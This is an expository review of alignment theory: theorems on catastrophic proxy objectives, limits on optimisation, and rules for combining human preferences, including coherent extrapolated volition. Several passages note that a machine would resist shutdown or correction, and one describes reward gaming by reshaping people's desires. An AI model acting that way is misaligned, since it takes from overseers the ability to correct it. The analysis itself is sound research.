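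Let *f* be the human value function, *g* the machine's, and η a number that is at least the lowest value *f* can take and below the highest. The function *g* is η-catastrophic for *f* if, for every set of starting probabilities and every optimiser, the expected human value is at most η in the limit of unlimited optimisation power. If η is the lowest value *f* can take, *g* is simply called catastrophic. A function that leads some optimisers to disaster and others to a good outcome doesn't meet the definition.

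The paper's simplest example is a railway junction where a machine controls two switches. People most want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and two turns cause a crash.

| Train 1 | Train 2 | Human value | Machine's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

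The machine agrees with people about three states out of four. Suppose all four start out equally likely and the machine uses the exponential rule. With no optimisation power, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent and the expected human value is 0.5. At *k* = 10, the chance of a crash is about 70 per cent and the expected value falls to 0.26. At *k* = 50, the chance of a crash is more than 99 per cent.

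Not every large error has this effect. An error about a bad state becomes dangerous when it raises that state's score above those of the good states. If the machine had given the crash 0.85 instead of 1.0, the error would still have been enormous, but a powerful machine would have sent both trains straight on, because that scored 0.9.

Two theorems show how rare errors must be to exclude catastrophe in a finite world where every value lies between 0 and 1. The developers guarantee that the machine disagrees with people in at most a share β of the states. Theorem 4.1 applies when people don't value all states equally and consider no state perfect, so *f* is always below 1. A catastrophic function can then pass the developers' test if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. A β that large allows at least one mistake, so the machine's function could be correct everywhere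 except in the worst state, which it gives a 1. If β is smaller, the test allows no mistakes.

The junction has four states, so the limit is one in four. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, so 20 switches give 1,048,576 states, and the test would have to rule out an error in even one of them.

Theorem 4.2 covers worlds where people consider some states perfect and assign at least three different values overall. A catastrophic function can pass if and only if β is at least the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the number of all states. Such a function has to get every perfect state wrong, because if it gave a 1 to even one of them, some optimiser could settle there and the function wouldn't meet the definition. It also has to overrate a terrible state, which is one more error. If 1,000 states out of a million are perfect, the developers can therefore allow up to 1,000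 errors and still exclude catastrophe in this strict sense. But this doesn't exclude a function that gives a 1 to both a perfect state and a crash, and some optimisers using that function would choose the crash.

The second theorem gives some support to people who think fragility is exaggerated. The more kinds of futures that people would be fully happy with, the more mistakes an objective must contain before it is certain to lead away from all of them.

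Cross and colleagues get a harsher result in a continuous world, where states are points in a bounded space. The developers can now require the machine's error to stay below a set tolerance in all but a small share of the space. However small they make the tolerance and the share, a catastrophic function still meets the requirement. One such function is the human function with a thin spike added at its lowest point, reaching 1, and small adjustments elsewhere. A machine that searches for the highest score would go straight to the spike, but developers who tested random points would probably miss it. If the spike covered one millionth of the space, a thousand random tests would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it.

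The result depends on the developers sampling from a smooth distribution. If they always checked the exact worst state, the fully catastrophic function would fail. But a function with a spike very close to that state would still pass, so the outcome could be almost as bad.

### Counting everything at the wrong rates

Cross and colleagues also study an objective that includes every attribute people value and rises whenever any of them does. Such an objective can still trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate. For example, an AI running a restaurant might have an objective that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. Some objectives of this kind would lead the AI to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

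The general result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where increasing any attribute requires reducing another. If the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic objective of this kind exists if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. Counting every attribute gets the machine to the frontier, but it may choose the point there that people like least. Reaching the worst state of all requires a world with an unusual shape, which the authors consider possible but not very natural.

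The harm from a wrong rate depends on the kind of mistake. If the machine maximises 2 ln *a* + ln *b*, which gives pleasantness twice its proper weight, it chooses about (66.7, 33.3). The true value is then 7.71, so people lose only about 0.1. With nine times the proper weight, it chooses (90, 10) and gains nothing over the starting point. If it instead maximises 1.01*a* + *b*, which has no diminishing returns, it moves every unit into pleasantness because each is worth slightly more there, and the true value goes to minus infinity. The programmers included both goods and nearly got their weights right, but this didn't help because their formula left out people's need for some of each.

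How fragile value is depends on the error in the objective. Doubling a weight did little harm here, but replacing a curve with a straight line was disastrous.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

These results all assume that the objective has a flaw. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a machine to avoid a fatal one.

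The designer's true reward function, *r*\*, gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. She can't state it in full, so she encodes what she can in a message *M* of *k* bits. The message could be code, or a file of choices people have made between pairs of outcomes. The machine builds its proxy, *r̂*, from the message. The chain is

*r*\* → *M* → *r̂*.

The mutual information I(*r*\*; *r̂*) measures, in bits, how much information one of these functions gives about the other. Suppose *r*\* is one of eight equally likely functions. A proxy that identifies it exactly carries 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a proxy that narrows it down to two candidates carries 2 bits. All the proxy's information about *r*\* comes from the message, so a message of *k* bits can provide at most *k* bits. Any lower bound on the mutual information is therefore a lower bound on the number of bits the designer must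 supply, whether she writes code or collects data.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The first, the contemporary value, is the best expected result from acting with no information, which is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. For example, a humanoid robot running on a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, the primordial value, is the best expected result from a superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly but maximises a randomly chosen reward function. Such a robot would rearrange everything to suit a goal that has nothing to do with people, and they take this value to be close to zero. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold between the two.

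Their main theorem gives the price of staying above the threshold:

I(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × D.

Here *p* measures how attainable outcomes are. A capable machine trying to produce a given outcome has some average chance of success across the environments it might face, and *p* is the highest such average for any outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what a machine with an arbitrary goal would achieve. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, applied to two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the other with probability equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the rewards that go with it.

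Some illustrative numbers show how the bound grows. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits.

If *p* is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. The factor 1/*p* arises because she writes the message without knowing which outcomes will be possible. The machine may be unable to reach any single good outcome she describes, so she needs a long list of alternatives. In the paper's example of an AI that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

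The theorem holds only under strong conditions. The designer fixes the objective in advance, the objective scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them, and the machine knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score. What people value also has to be independent of what is possible. The most doubtful condition is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent random draws from the same distribution. Under that condition, learning that one outcome is terrible would tell us nothing about any other, even one that differs only in the position of a single cup.

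Real values are more consistent than this condition assumes. Someone who objects to one deadly fire objects to the next one too. The condition in effect assumes an extreme version of complexity of value, in which a separate coin toss decides the value of every outcome. It also conflicts with any upper limit on how complex human values are. If a gigabyte were enough to describe them completely, it would also be enough for a perfect objective, and no theorem could show that a safe one needs more.

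Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second version in which outcomes form groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. Different groups remain independent. The bound has the same form, but *p* is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that this chance could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for narrow groups, but much less plausible for a broad one such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt", which a capable machine could reach in many ways. If *p* were close to 1 for such a group, the bound in the example would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4. The theorem is therefore strong evidence only if good outcomes don't form broad groups that a machine can recognise.

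### Why a weaker machine can do better

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and the bound on bits both describe what happens at the end of a long search. Before that, a flawed objective can be useful. In the table of pleasantness and variety, a machine that stopped anywhere between (30, 30) and (90, 10) would have left people better off.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version, which they call Goldilocks' law. They penalise the machine for moving away from the best policies available to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. They show that, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some strength of penalty give a better result than the contemporary value. The proof requires only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that those ignorant policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, so that the machine has something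 to choose between.

In practice, developers often limit optimisation by training language models with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, and they can also stop training early. A quantiliser would limit it further by picking at random from the best-scoring share of its options instead of taking the best one. But the theorem shows only that a good stopping point exists. Finding it may require the knowledge of people's values that the designer couldn't write into the objective.

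Neth discusses a similar policy of running the machine until things get worse and then switching it off. This requires much less than writing a correct objective, since people only have to know whether life is improving. Even that can be hard to tell, because the damage may show up late or in something nobody measures, and other events may hide it. The policy also fails if the machine resists being switched off.

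Another method that Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, the machine trades only between the features that matter most and least at that point. Given compactness, it would converge on the best state. But the designer would have to measure every feature and know how much each one matters in every state, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

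### Whether the fatal errors are likely

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic objectives exist but, as they acknowledge, this doesn't show how often training would produce one. The thin spike on the worst state is artificial. Estimating how often such objectives would arise would require a probability for each objective that training might produce. They consider giving simpler functions a higher probability, but the choice of programming language used to measure simplicity can then make the probability of catastrophe almost anything.

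We still have reason to expect harmful errors without assuming an adversary. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and the objective overrates ten of them so badly that they score above all the others. A machine that picked a plan at random would choose one of the ten only once in 100,000 tries, but one that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose one of them every time. If the errors fall at random, the chosen plan is as good as a typical plan. That is tolerable if most plans are harmless, but disastrous if most of them, fully carried out, would leave little that people value.

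Errors in a learned objective may not be random, however. If a model has learned that one crash is bad, it will probably also give a low score to a similar crash. Its worst mistakes are more likely in unfamiliar situations, where it has few examples to learn from. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), cited by Marklund and colleagues, found that networks trained to label pictures could assign labels with very high confidence to images that no person would recognise. Neth cites similar evidence from language models, in work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Optimising harder for a simplified reward model at first raised the score that stood for the true reward, then lowered it. In both cases researchers had to push the system towards high scores to find the failure, and the failure did not destroy everything of value.

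Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, isn't persuaded that every gap between an objective and what is truly good would lose everything of value. She points out that the usual examples come from people writing values down and leaving one out entirely. An objective learned from data might be wrong in a milder way, and the future it produces might look to people like a wonderful utopia, though not the best one. The bound of 2*e* shows that this is possible. How likely it is depends on how accurate the learned objective stays in situations far from its training data.

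She also objects that the fragility argument tends to assume an AI takes over quickly and keeps its first objective forever. If AI systems instead become a growing part of an economy where people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct mistakes faster than the systems gain influence. She adds that the institutions steering the world today aren't perfectly aligned with human values either, so an imperfect AI might be an improvement. But correction helps only while people can still notice the problem and act on it, and a machine that would score lower if corrected has an incentive to stop them.

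The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which values are fragile, and under which kinds of optimisation. He thinks the standard example of a universe full of paperclips is misleading, because paperclips are more than slightly different from what people value. A fairer test would be an AI that wants to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It might behave almost exactly as people hope in ordinary circumstances, with the odd concepts leading to disaster only under extreme optimisation. He also notes that some goals are easy to satisfy. For example, an AI that wants at least one paperclip needs no more resources once it has made one.

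Carlsmith suggests that an AI could also have some direct concern for what other people value. In the pleasantness and variety example, this would mean adding the true value to the flawed objective, so that the machine maximises *a* + (ln *a* + ln *b*). The machine still mostly maximises pleasantness, but it now stops reducing variety when *b* is just under 1, which leaves people with a true value of about 4.6. People still lose a great deal, but the loss no longer grows without limit. However, the small added term has to be right, because a machine with a slightly wrong idea of what people value would protect that wrong idea instead.

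The same reasoning applies to disagreements between people. If two people's values differ slightly even after careful reflection, and extreme optimisation turns slight differences into very different outcomes, then each might find little to value in a future optimised entirely for the other. Carlsmith treats this as a consequence of the fragility claim and a reason to examine that claim closely. If the claim is true, the choice of whose values the machine optimises matters much more than it would if approximately correct values were good enough.

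## Combining the values of many people into one function

Suppose a team had a complete and accurate record of every person's preferences. A sovereign would still need a single ranking of outcomes to act on, and the third premise is that the record doesn't determine that ranking. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining people's preferences, and rules that all look fair can lead to very different futures.

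### Majorities that go round in a circle

Ana, Ben and Chloe live near an empty island, which an AI can cover with forest, farms or a town.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Forest | Farms | Town |
| Ben | Farms | Town | Forest |
| Chloe | Town | Forest | Farms |

The obvious way to combine people's rankings is to follow the majority on each pair of options. Ana and Chloe prefer forest to farms, Ana and Ben prefer farms to a town, and Ben and Chloe prefer a town to forest. Each option loses to another by two votes to one. A utility function would have to give forest a higher number than farms, farms a higher number than the town, and the town a higher number than forest. No three numbers can satisfy all three conditions, although each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

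The AI could hold two votes, the first between two of the options and the second between the winner and the third option, but then the order decides the result. If the first vote is between forest and farms, forest wins and then loses to the town. If the first vote is between farms and the town, forest is the final winner, and if it is between the town and forest, farms are.

### Arrow's theorem

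The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered every rule that takes the rankings of two or more people over at least three options and turns them into a ranking for the group. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
2. The group's ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
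3. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
4. The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others think.

People can still build a group ranking from individual rankings, but they have to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions, and giving up any of them has a drawback.

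A team could stop requiring the rule to work for all rankings. Majority voting by an odd number of people never produces a cycle if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Opinions on the speed limit might follow this pattern, but whole futures differ in too many ways for everyone to arrange them along the same line.

If the group's ranking may have gaps, one option is for the AI to rank one outcome above another only when everyone agrees. Each person then has a veto, and the ranking leaves most choices open, so the AI would need another rule for those choices. Giving up the third condition would allow the AI to choose a future that everyone likes less than another it could have brought about, which nobody has a reason to want. Accepting a dictator gives a consistent function, but it represents only one person's values.

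The fourth condition is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and many voting rules violate it. In a Borda count, for example, each person gives 2 points to their first choice out of three, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two people rank B above C above A. Then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. If C isn't on the list, A beats B by three votes to two. Listing C changes the winner from A to B, even though all five people think C is worse than B.

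A team using this method would have to decide which possible futures to include, since futures don't come in a short list with official rules for getting onto it, as election candidates do. The team would also have to decide whether two futures that differ by one tree count separately. Those decisions could change the result even if nobody cared about the difference.

### Adding up strengths of preference

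Rankings also omit how much people care. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers an AI that must choose any option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be slightly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. The AI would do so, no matter how strongly the minority objects. Cederborg notes that voting rules with this property are less dangerous in ordinary politics, because a narrow majority that barely cares about persecuting people won't risk a civil war over it, but a powerful AI could remove that risk.

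A rule that uses strengths of preference needs a way to measure them, and economists usually do this by looking at how a person would choose between gambles. Suppose Ana would swap farms for a gamble between forest and a town only if the chance of forest were more than 80 per cent. On a scale where a town is worth 0 to her and forest is worth 1, farms are worth 0.8.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining such numbers. He assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility and that the group's ranking does so too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent as well. The group's utility *W* must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities *u*, apart from a constant that affects no choice:

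*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

The assumption about indifference means that the group's utility depends only on the individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their utilities for the two, and the same holds for the group. The group's utility can be consistent with all such averages only if it is the sum of the individual utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

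Harsanyi's theorem gives the form of the function but not the weights. If the team multiplies all of Ana's utilities by ten, her choices stay the same, and dividing her weight by ten keeps *W* the same too. "Give everyone equal weight" is therefore an incomplete instruction until somebody fixes a scale for each person's utilities.

Suppose one person scores future X at 100 and future Y at 0, while two others each score X at 0 and Y at 10.

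| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the raw scores | 100 | 20 |
| Sum after scaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |

X ranks higher on the raw scores, but Y ranks higher once the scores are scaled. The two would tie if a point from the first person counted a fifth as much as a point from either of the others. Even though the team fully knows all three people's preferences, it still has to decide how much a point from each person is worth.

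Some people also reject Harsanyi's assumptions. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may care about fairness. If two equally ill patients need the only dose of a medicine, many people would rather toss a coin than give it directly to one of them. But if giving it to either patient is equally good, a group that ranks options by expected utility can't prefer the coin toss to giving it directly to the first patient.

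### Comparing one person's preferences with another's

In the example, X is the better choice if the first person really cares ten times as much as each of the others. Gambles can't show whether this is true, because they only compare preferences within one person. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that science offers no way to compare satisfaction between people.

One reply is that people compare how much things matter to different people every day. A parent with one painkiller gives it to the child with the broken arm, not the one with the grazed knee. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. This works fairly well for pain, because human bodies are similar, but it is much less reliable when one person holds a mountain sacred and another needs a job in the mine that would destroy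 it.

Rough comparisons between people are good enough for some decisions. If an AI were dividing resources between two people who each benefit less from every extra unit, giving one of them twice the proper weight would do little harm. But if the AI had to choose between X and Y, with no mix possible, a modest error in the weights could lead it to choose the wrong one.

The team could instead scale everyone's scores from 0 to 1 and defend this as giving people an equal say, whether or not they care equally. But the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the list also includes a horrible future, Z, which the two people who favour Y score at −90 and the first person scores at 0. Those two people's scores now run from −90 to 10, so X scales to 0.9 and Y to 1 for each of them. The totals become 2.8 for X and 2 for Y, so adding Z switches the choice from Y to X, even though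 nobody prefers Z to either of them. A list of everything a superintelligence could do contains something terrible for nearly everyone, which would shrink most ordinary disagreements to almost nothing on the 0 to 1 scale.

This is the same failure of independence as in the Borda count. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when the rule can use how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare those strengths between people.

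Another method rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Cederborg objects that this would favour Bob, who gives the top score to exactly one future and the lowest score to all the others. If there are a million futures, Bob's scores hardly vary, so giving them a variance of 1 stretches the gap between his favourite and the rest to about 1,000. For someone whose scores are spread evenly between best and worst, the whole range is only about 3.5. Bob could therefore outvote 288 such people, even if his favourite was the worst future for all of them. His advantage grows with the square root of the number of futures, so with about 10²¹ futures he could outvote eight billion people.

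The variance method gives some extra power to anyone who cares about fewer things than other people do, though nobody is likely to have preferences quite like Bob's. Scaling from 0 to 1 would stop him from getting more than one person's influence.

Bargaining avoids comparing one person's gains with another's. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of people's gains over their fallback, which is what they would get if talks failed. Multiplying one person's scale by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the chosen outcome stays the same. The outcome does depend on the fallback, because a person who has little to lose if talks fail can hold out for more.

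### Inconsistent and uninformed preferences

The record of each person's preferences was idealised. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes somebody who would choose onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Behavioural economists have produced circular preferences like these by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. No utility function fits this person's choices because they run in a circle, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe.

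It is still possible to help this person. Arbital suggests seeing which topping they choose when offered all three, finding out which one they enjoy most, or predicting what they would ask for if they understood their own inconsistency. They could also choose for themselves, while the helper makes sure the pizza isn't poisoned. These methods can give different answers, so the team would have to choose between them before it could combine different people's values.

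Preferences also change. A man who wants to be a monk at 20 may want a family at 35, and whoever writes the function has to decide how much each wish counts. If the function counts whatever he ends up wanting, a powerful machine could earn a high reward by giving him desires that are easier to satisfy.

Other preferences rest on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, and most people would say he really wants box B.

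Even informed and consistent preferences may be the wrong input. People who have lived with deprivation often learn to want little, and some people want others to suffer. A machine could instead serve people's interests, meaning what is good for them, or respect their rights. Rights are hard to include in a sum, because if the right not to be tortured is given a very large but finite value, enough tiny benefits to other people will outweigh it. Nobody can infer from people's choices which interests and rights matter, since people can choose badly.

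Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), reject the claims that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should aim to satisfy them. They propose that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. This is easier to apply to an assistant than to an AI that runs the world, since no existing job resembles the latter.

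### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) deals with both disagreement and confused preferences. The AI starts with a model of each existing person's mind. It then predicts what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. Yudkowsky adds the last condition because people's moral views develop partly through dealing with others.

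He uses three terms to describe how reliable such a prediction is. "Spread" is how unpredictable the answer is. "Muddle" is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, for example when someone will complain whether or not they get a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Box B is at short distance, because Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside. A wish that would seem obvious to him only after years of education is at medium distance, and one he would find incomprehensible is at long distance.

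These terms affect what the AI may do. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world towards one particular future, and uncertainty weakens a "yes" faster than a "no". On Yudkowsky's account, if people's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow, that would probably be a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

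When people's wishes conflict, the AI mostly does not intervene. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want protection from a paperclip maximiser, but people would still like different pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the paperclip maximiser and let people choose their own pizza. If the AI found no agreement on anything, it should stop rather than force an answer.

According to Yudkowsky, a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent, so agreement in this sense isn't the same as a majority. This avoids the problem of Cederborg's indifferent majority, but CEV still requires the AI to compare how strongly different people care, and the 2004 text gives no formula for doing so. Yudkowsky was still changing his mind about the rules for agreement as he wrote, and came to think they might not belong in the AI's first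 procedure.

Yudkowsky meant that procedure to be temporary. The AI would first use it to work out what procedure people would want, and then switch to that one. The programmers would need only a starting point good enough to lead to a better one. The starting point still matters because, as he acknowledges, different ones might lead to different procedures, each of which would select itself if used to choose a replacement.

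### Whether people would agree

A common objection to CEV is that people might never agree, however long they thought. Yudkowsky replies that many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people wish they didn't have. He also argues that goodwill adds up across people in a way that hatred doesn't. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well.

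This is a reason to expect some agreement, but hatred doesn't always cancel out. If many groups hate the same small minority, their wishes add up too. Yudkowsky also concedes that even one person might develop in different directions, since versions of Fred with different histories would probably design different AIs. If small accidents in the order of Fred's education can change his conclusions, the prediction may depend on how the programmers choose to educate him.

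Arbital argues that people can agree to use CEV even if they expect to disagree about its results. It compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's estimate built in, but both could accept one that works out the mass from evidence. However, the electron has a single mass that experiments can measure, while two people with different values may have no equivalent fact to discover. Even without such a fact, people find it easier to accept a procedure before they know who will gain from it.

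### Who counts and who could lose

Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive when the AI starts and use their combined wishes to decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. This avoids leaving the question to the programmers, but those outside the first group have no say in whether they are included.

Being in the first group doesn't guarantee safety either. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20 per cent of people cared about others after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it, or might remove the 20 per cent from the procedure. He regards this as a real possibility under CEV but still declines to write in a bill of rights. He thinks programmers who fix the result in advance are taking over the world, and he expects at least three of any ten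 rights he wrote down to be wrong.

His main safeguard is that the programmers could stop. They could appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He says they mustn't keep adjusting the procedure until it gives results they like, though he would allow them about three attempts. But the judge may reject a good future simply because it is strange, much as many people in 1800 would have rejected the year 2000.

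The AI could instead follow each person's extrapolated wishes separately, so that no majority could overrule anyone. Yudkowsky objects that the programmers would then have to settle permanently who counts as a person and how one person may affect another. He thinks a collective procedure could later hand decisions over to individuals, but a system built around individuals couldn't switch to a collective procedure. He also worries that a machine that followed only a six-month-old's wishes might turn the infant into something other than an adult, since a six-month-old has no wish to become one.

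A later version of CEV uses a parliament to protect minorities. Each person has a delegate who bargains on their behalf, and the delegates negotiate as if a randomly chosen person would decide everything if talks failed. This gives even small groups some bargaining power. But Thomas Cederborg pointed out that it gives the most power to whoever most wants to hurt other people, and Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023.

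Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want everybody else to live in hell. Say that a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, an empty one 0, and hell −100. If talks fail and everyone else would choose the good future, an ordinary person can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than nothing, so ordinary people would give up the whole good future to avoid it. If the hostile group were half that size, the expected value would be 0.495, and the group could still take about half of the good future.

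Commenters on Cederborg's earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, doubted that this would matter in practice. One argued that true fanatics are rare and that people who advocate eternal torture would probably stop after reflection. The same commenter suggested that future minds, unlike people today, might be able to feel as much happiness as suffering. If hell were worth −1 instead of −100, the expected value would be 0.98, and the hostile group could take only 2 per cent. The danger therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcomes are and how many people would still want them after reflection, both of which are unknown.

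Cederborg replied that the procedure rewards cruelty in any population, even one with no fanatics of the usual kind. He also finds problems with the obvious fixes. If the delegates don't have to fear a random choice, a 51 per cent majority can again do as it likes. Requiring the AI to make nobody worse off rules out every option, including inaction, because with billions of people each option disappoints somebody.

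His own suggestion, in a reply to a comment on that post, is that the AI count a preference about another person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of counting it. This would exclude the wish to see Steve suffer. It wouldn't protect Steve from preferences that never mention him, such as a wish to flood the valley where he lives. Somebody would also still have to define well-being.

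### Keeping disagreement visible

Companies that develop language models have to combine preferences in practice, because they collect ratings from people who disagree. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that standard training on human feedback fits a model to average preferences and so hides legitimate differences between groups. If 60 people rate an answer 5 and 40 rate it 1, the average is 3.4, and a developer who looks only at the average can't tell this answer from one that nearly everybody found acceptable.

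Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell and others argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the field that includes Arrow's theorem, should guide how developers handle conflicting human feedback. Several methods try to preserve the disagreement. Jury learning models different evaluators' judgements separately instead of averaging them. The "Habermas Machine" imitates democratic deliberation, in which people state opposing views, debate them and revise them. Other methods, inspired by "Overton pluralism", treat a range of viewpoints as acceptable instead of looking for a single best answer.

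These methods suit a system that answers questions, since it can describe three opinions about a dam to the same person, but a system that decides whether to build the dam can't act on all three. It can use a jury to learn who would object and why, but somebody must still choose the jurors and decide how many objections are enough.

LaCroix doubts that "human values" are a usable target, because the more people a machine has to serve, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until they share effectively none. Only broad terms such as justice and welfare remain, and these are too vague to specify what a machine should do. This seems slightly too strong, since nearly everyone would agree that a machine should not turn them into paperclips. But such agreements mostly rule futures out, and a reward function for a sovereign AI also has to rank the futures that are left.

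LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance. He borrows from economics the idea of a principal, a person on whose behalf somebody else acts. A system can serve one principal well and another badly. Predictive policing software, for example, learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police already patrolled. The software sends officers back to the same districts, where they make more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. Residents of those districts suffer most of the harm and have the least power to correct the system. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to align it. He expects the difficulty to grow as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts them with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a precise goal and few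 people whose values could conflict over it.

Some philosophers, including Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, hope that people who disagree about values could still agree on a fair process for choosing them. LaCroix thinks such a process would help decide whose values count, but it wouldn't make the resulting objective accurate or let people check what the system does. He also points out that people with more money and expertise would have more influence over the process.

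People may disagree about processes for the same reasons they disagree about outcomes. In the Borda example, the three people who want A would do better by dropping C and taking a simple majority vote, while the two who want B would do better with the Borda count. Countries live with imperfect voting rules partly because a group that loses one election can win the next, or campaign to change the rules. LaCroix wants institutions that can similarly keep reopening decisions about AI. Institutions could do this only if people can still change the AI system, and a sovereign with a fixed utility function would have a reason to prevent such changes.

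## Applying the function to the whole reachable universe

A function that only ranks plans for a city can draw on people's existing judgements about hospitals, parks and traffic. According to the fourth premise, a sovereign whose scope is the whole universe would also need scores for futures that nobody has lived in and few people have thought about. Even a complete record of human opinion, with an agreed rule for combining it, would not cover all of these futures.

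Moral views that agree about ordinary life also disagree about extreme cases. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that moral systems all grew out of the same familiar examples, so they all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. In Alexander's caricature of the extremes, utilitarians fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious moralists have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city center and end on opposite sides of the map.

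Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make a similar point about theories of well-being in *No Easy Eutopia*. Money, education and health usually help people today, whichever theory is right. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds could follow one theory at the expense of the others, so it would matter a great deal which theory its reward function contained.

### How many people there should be

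A sovereign in charge of billions of galaxies would have to decide how many people should ever exist, which city councils rarely have to do. Suppose it can create either of two populations, where a welfare of 0 means a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Population | Welfare of each person | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
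| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 billion | 1 |

The larger population scores higher if the function adds up welfare, and the smaller one scores higher if it averages welfare. Knowing more about the people involved wouldn't settle which rule to use.

The total rule leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Under this rule, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population whose members' lives are barely worth living would be better (*The Repugnant Conclusion*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

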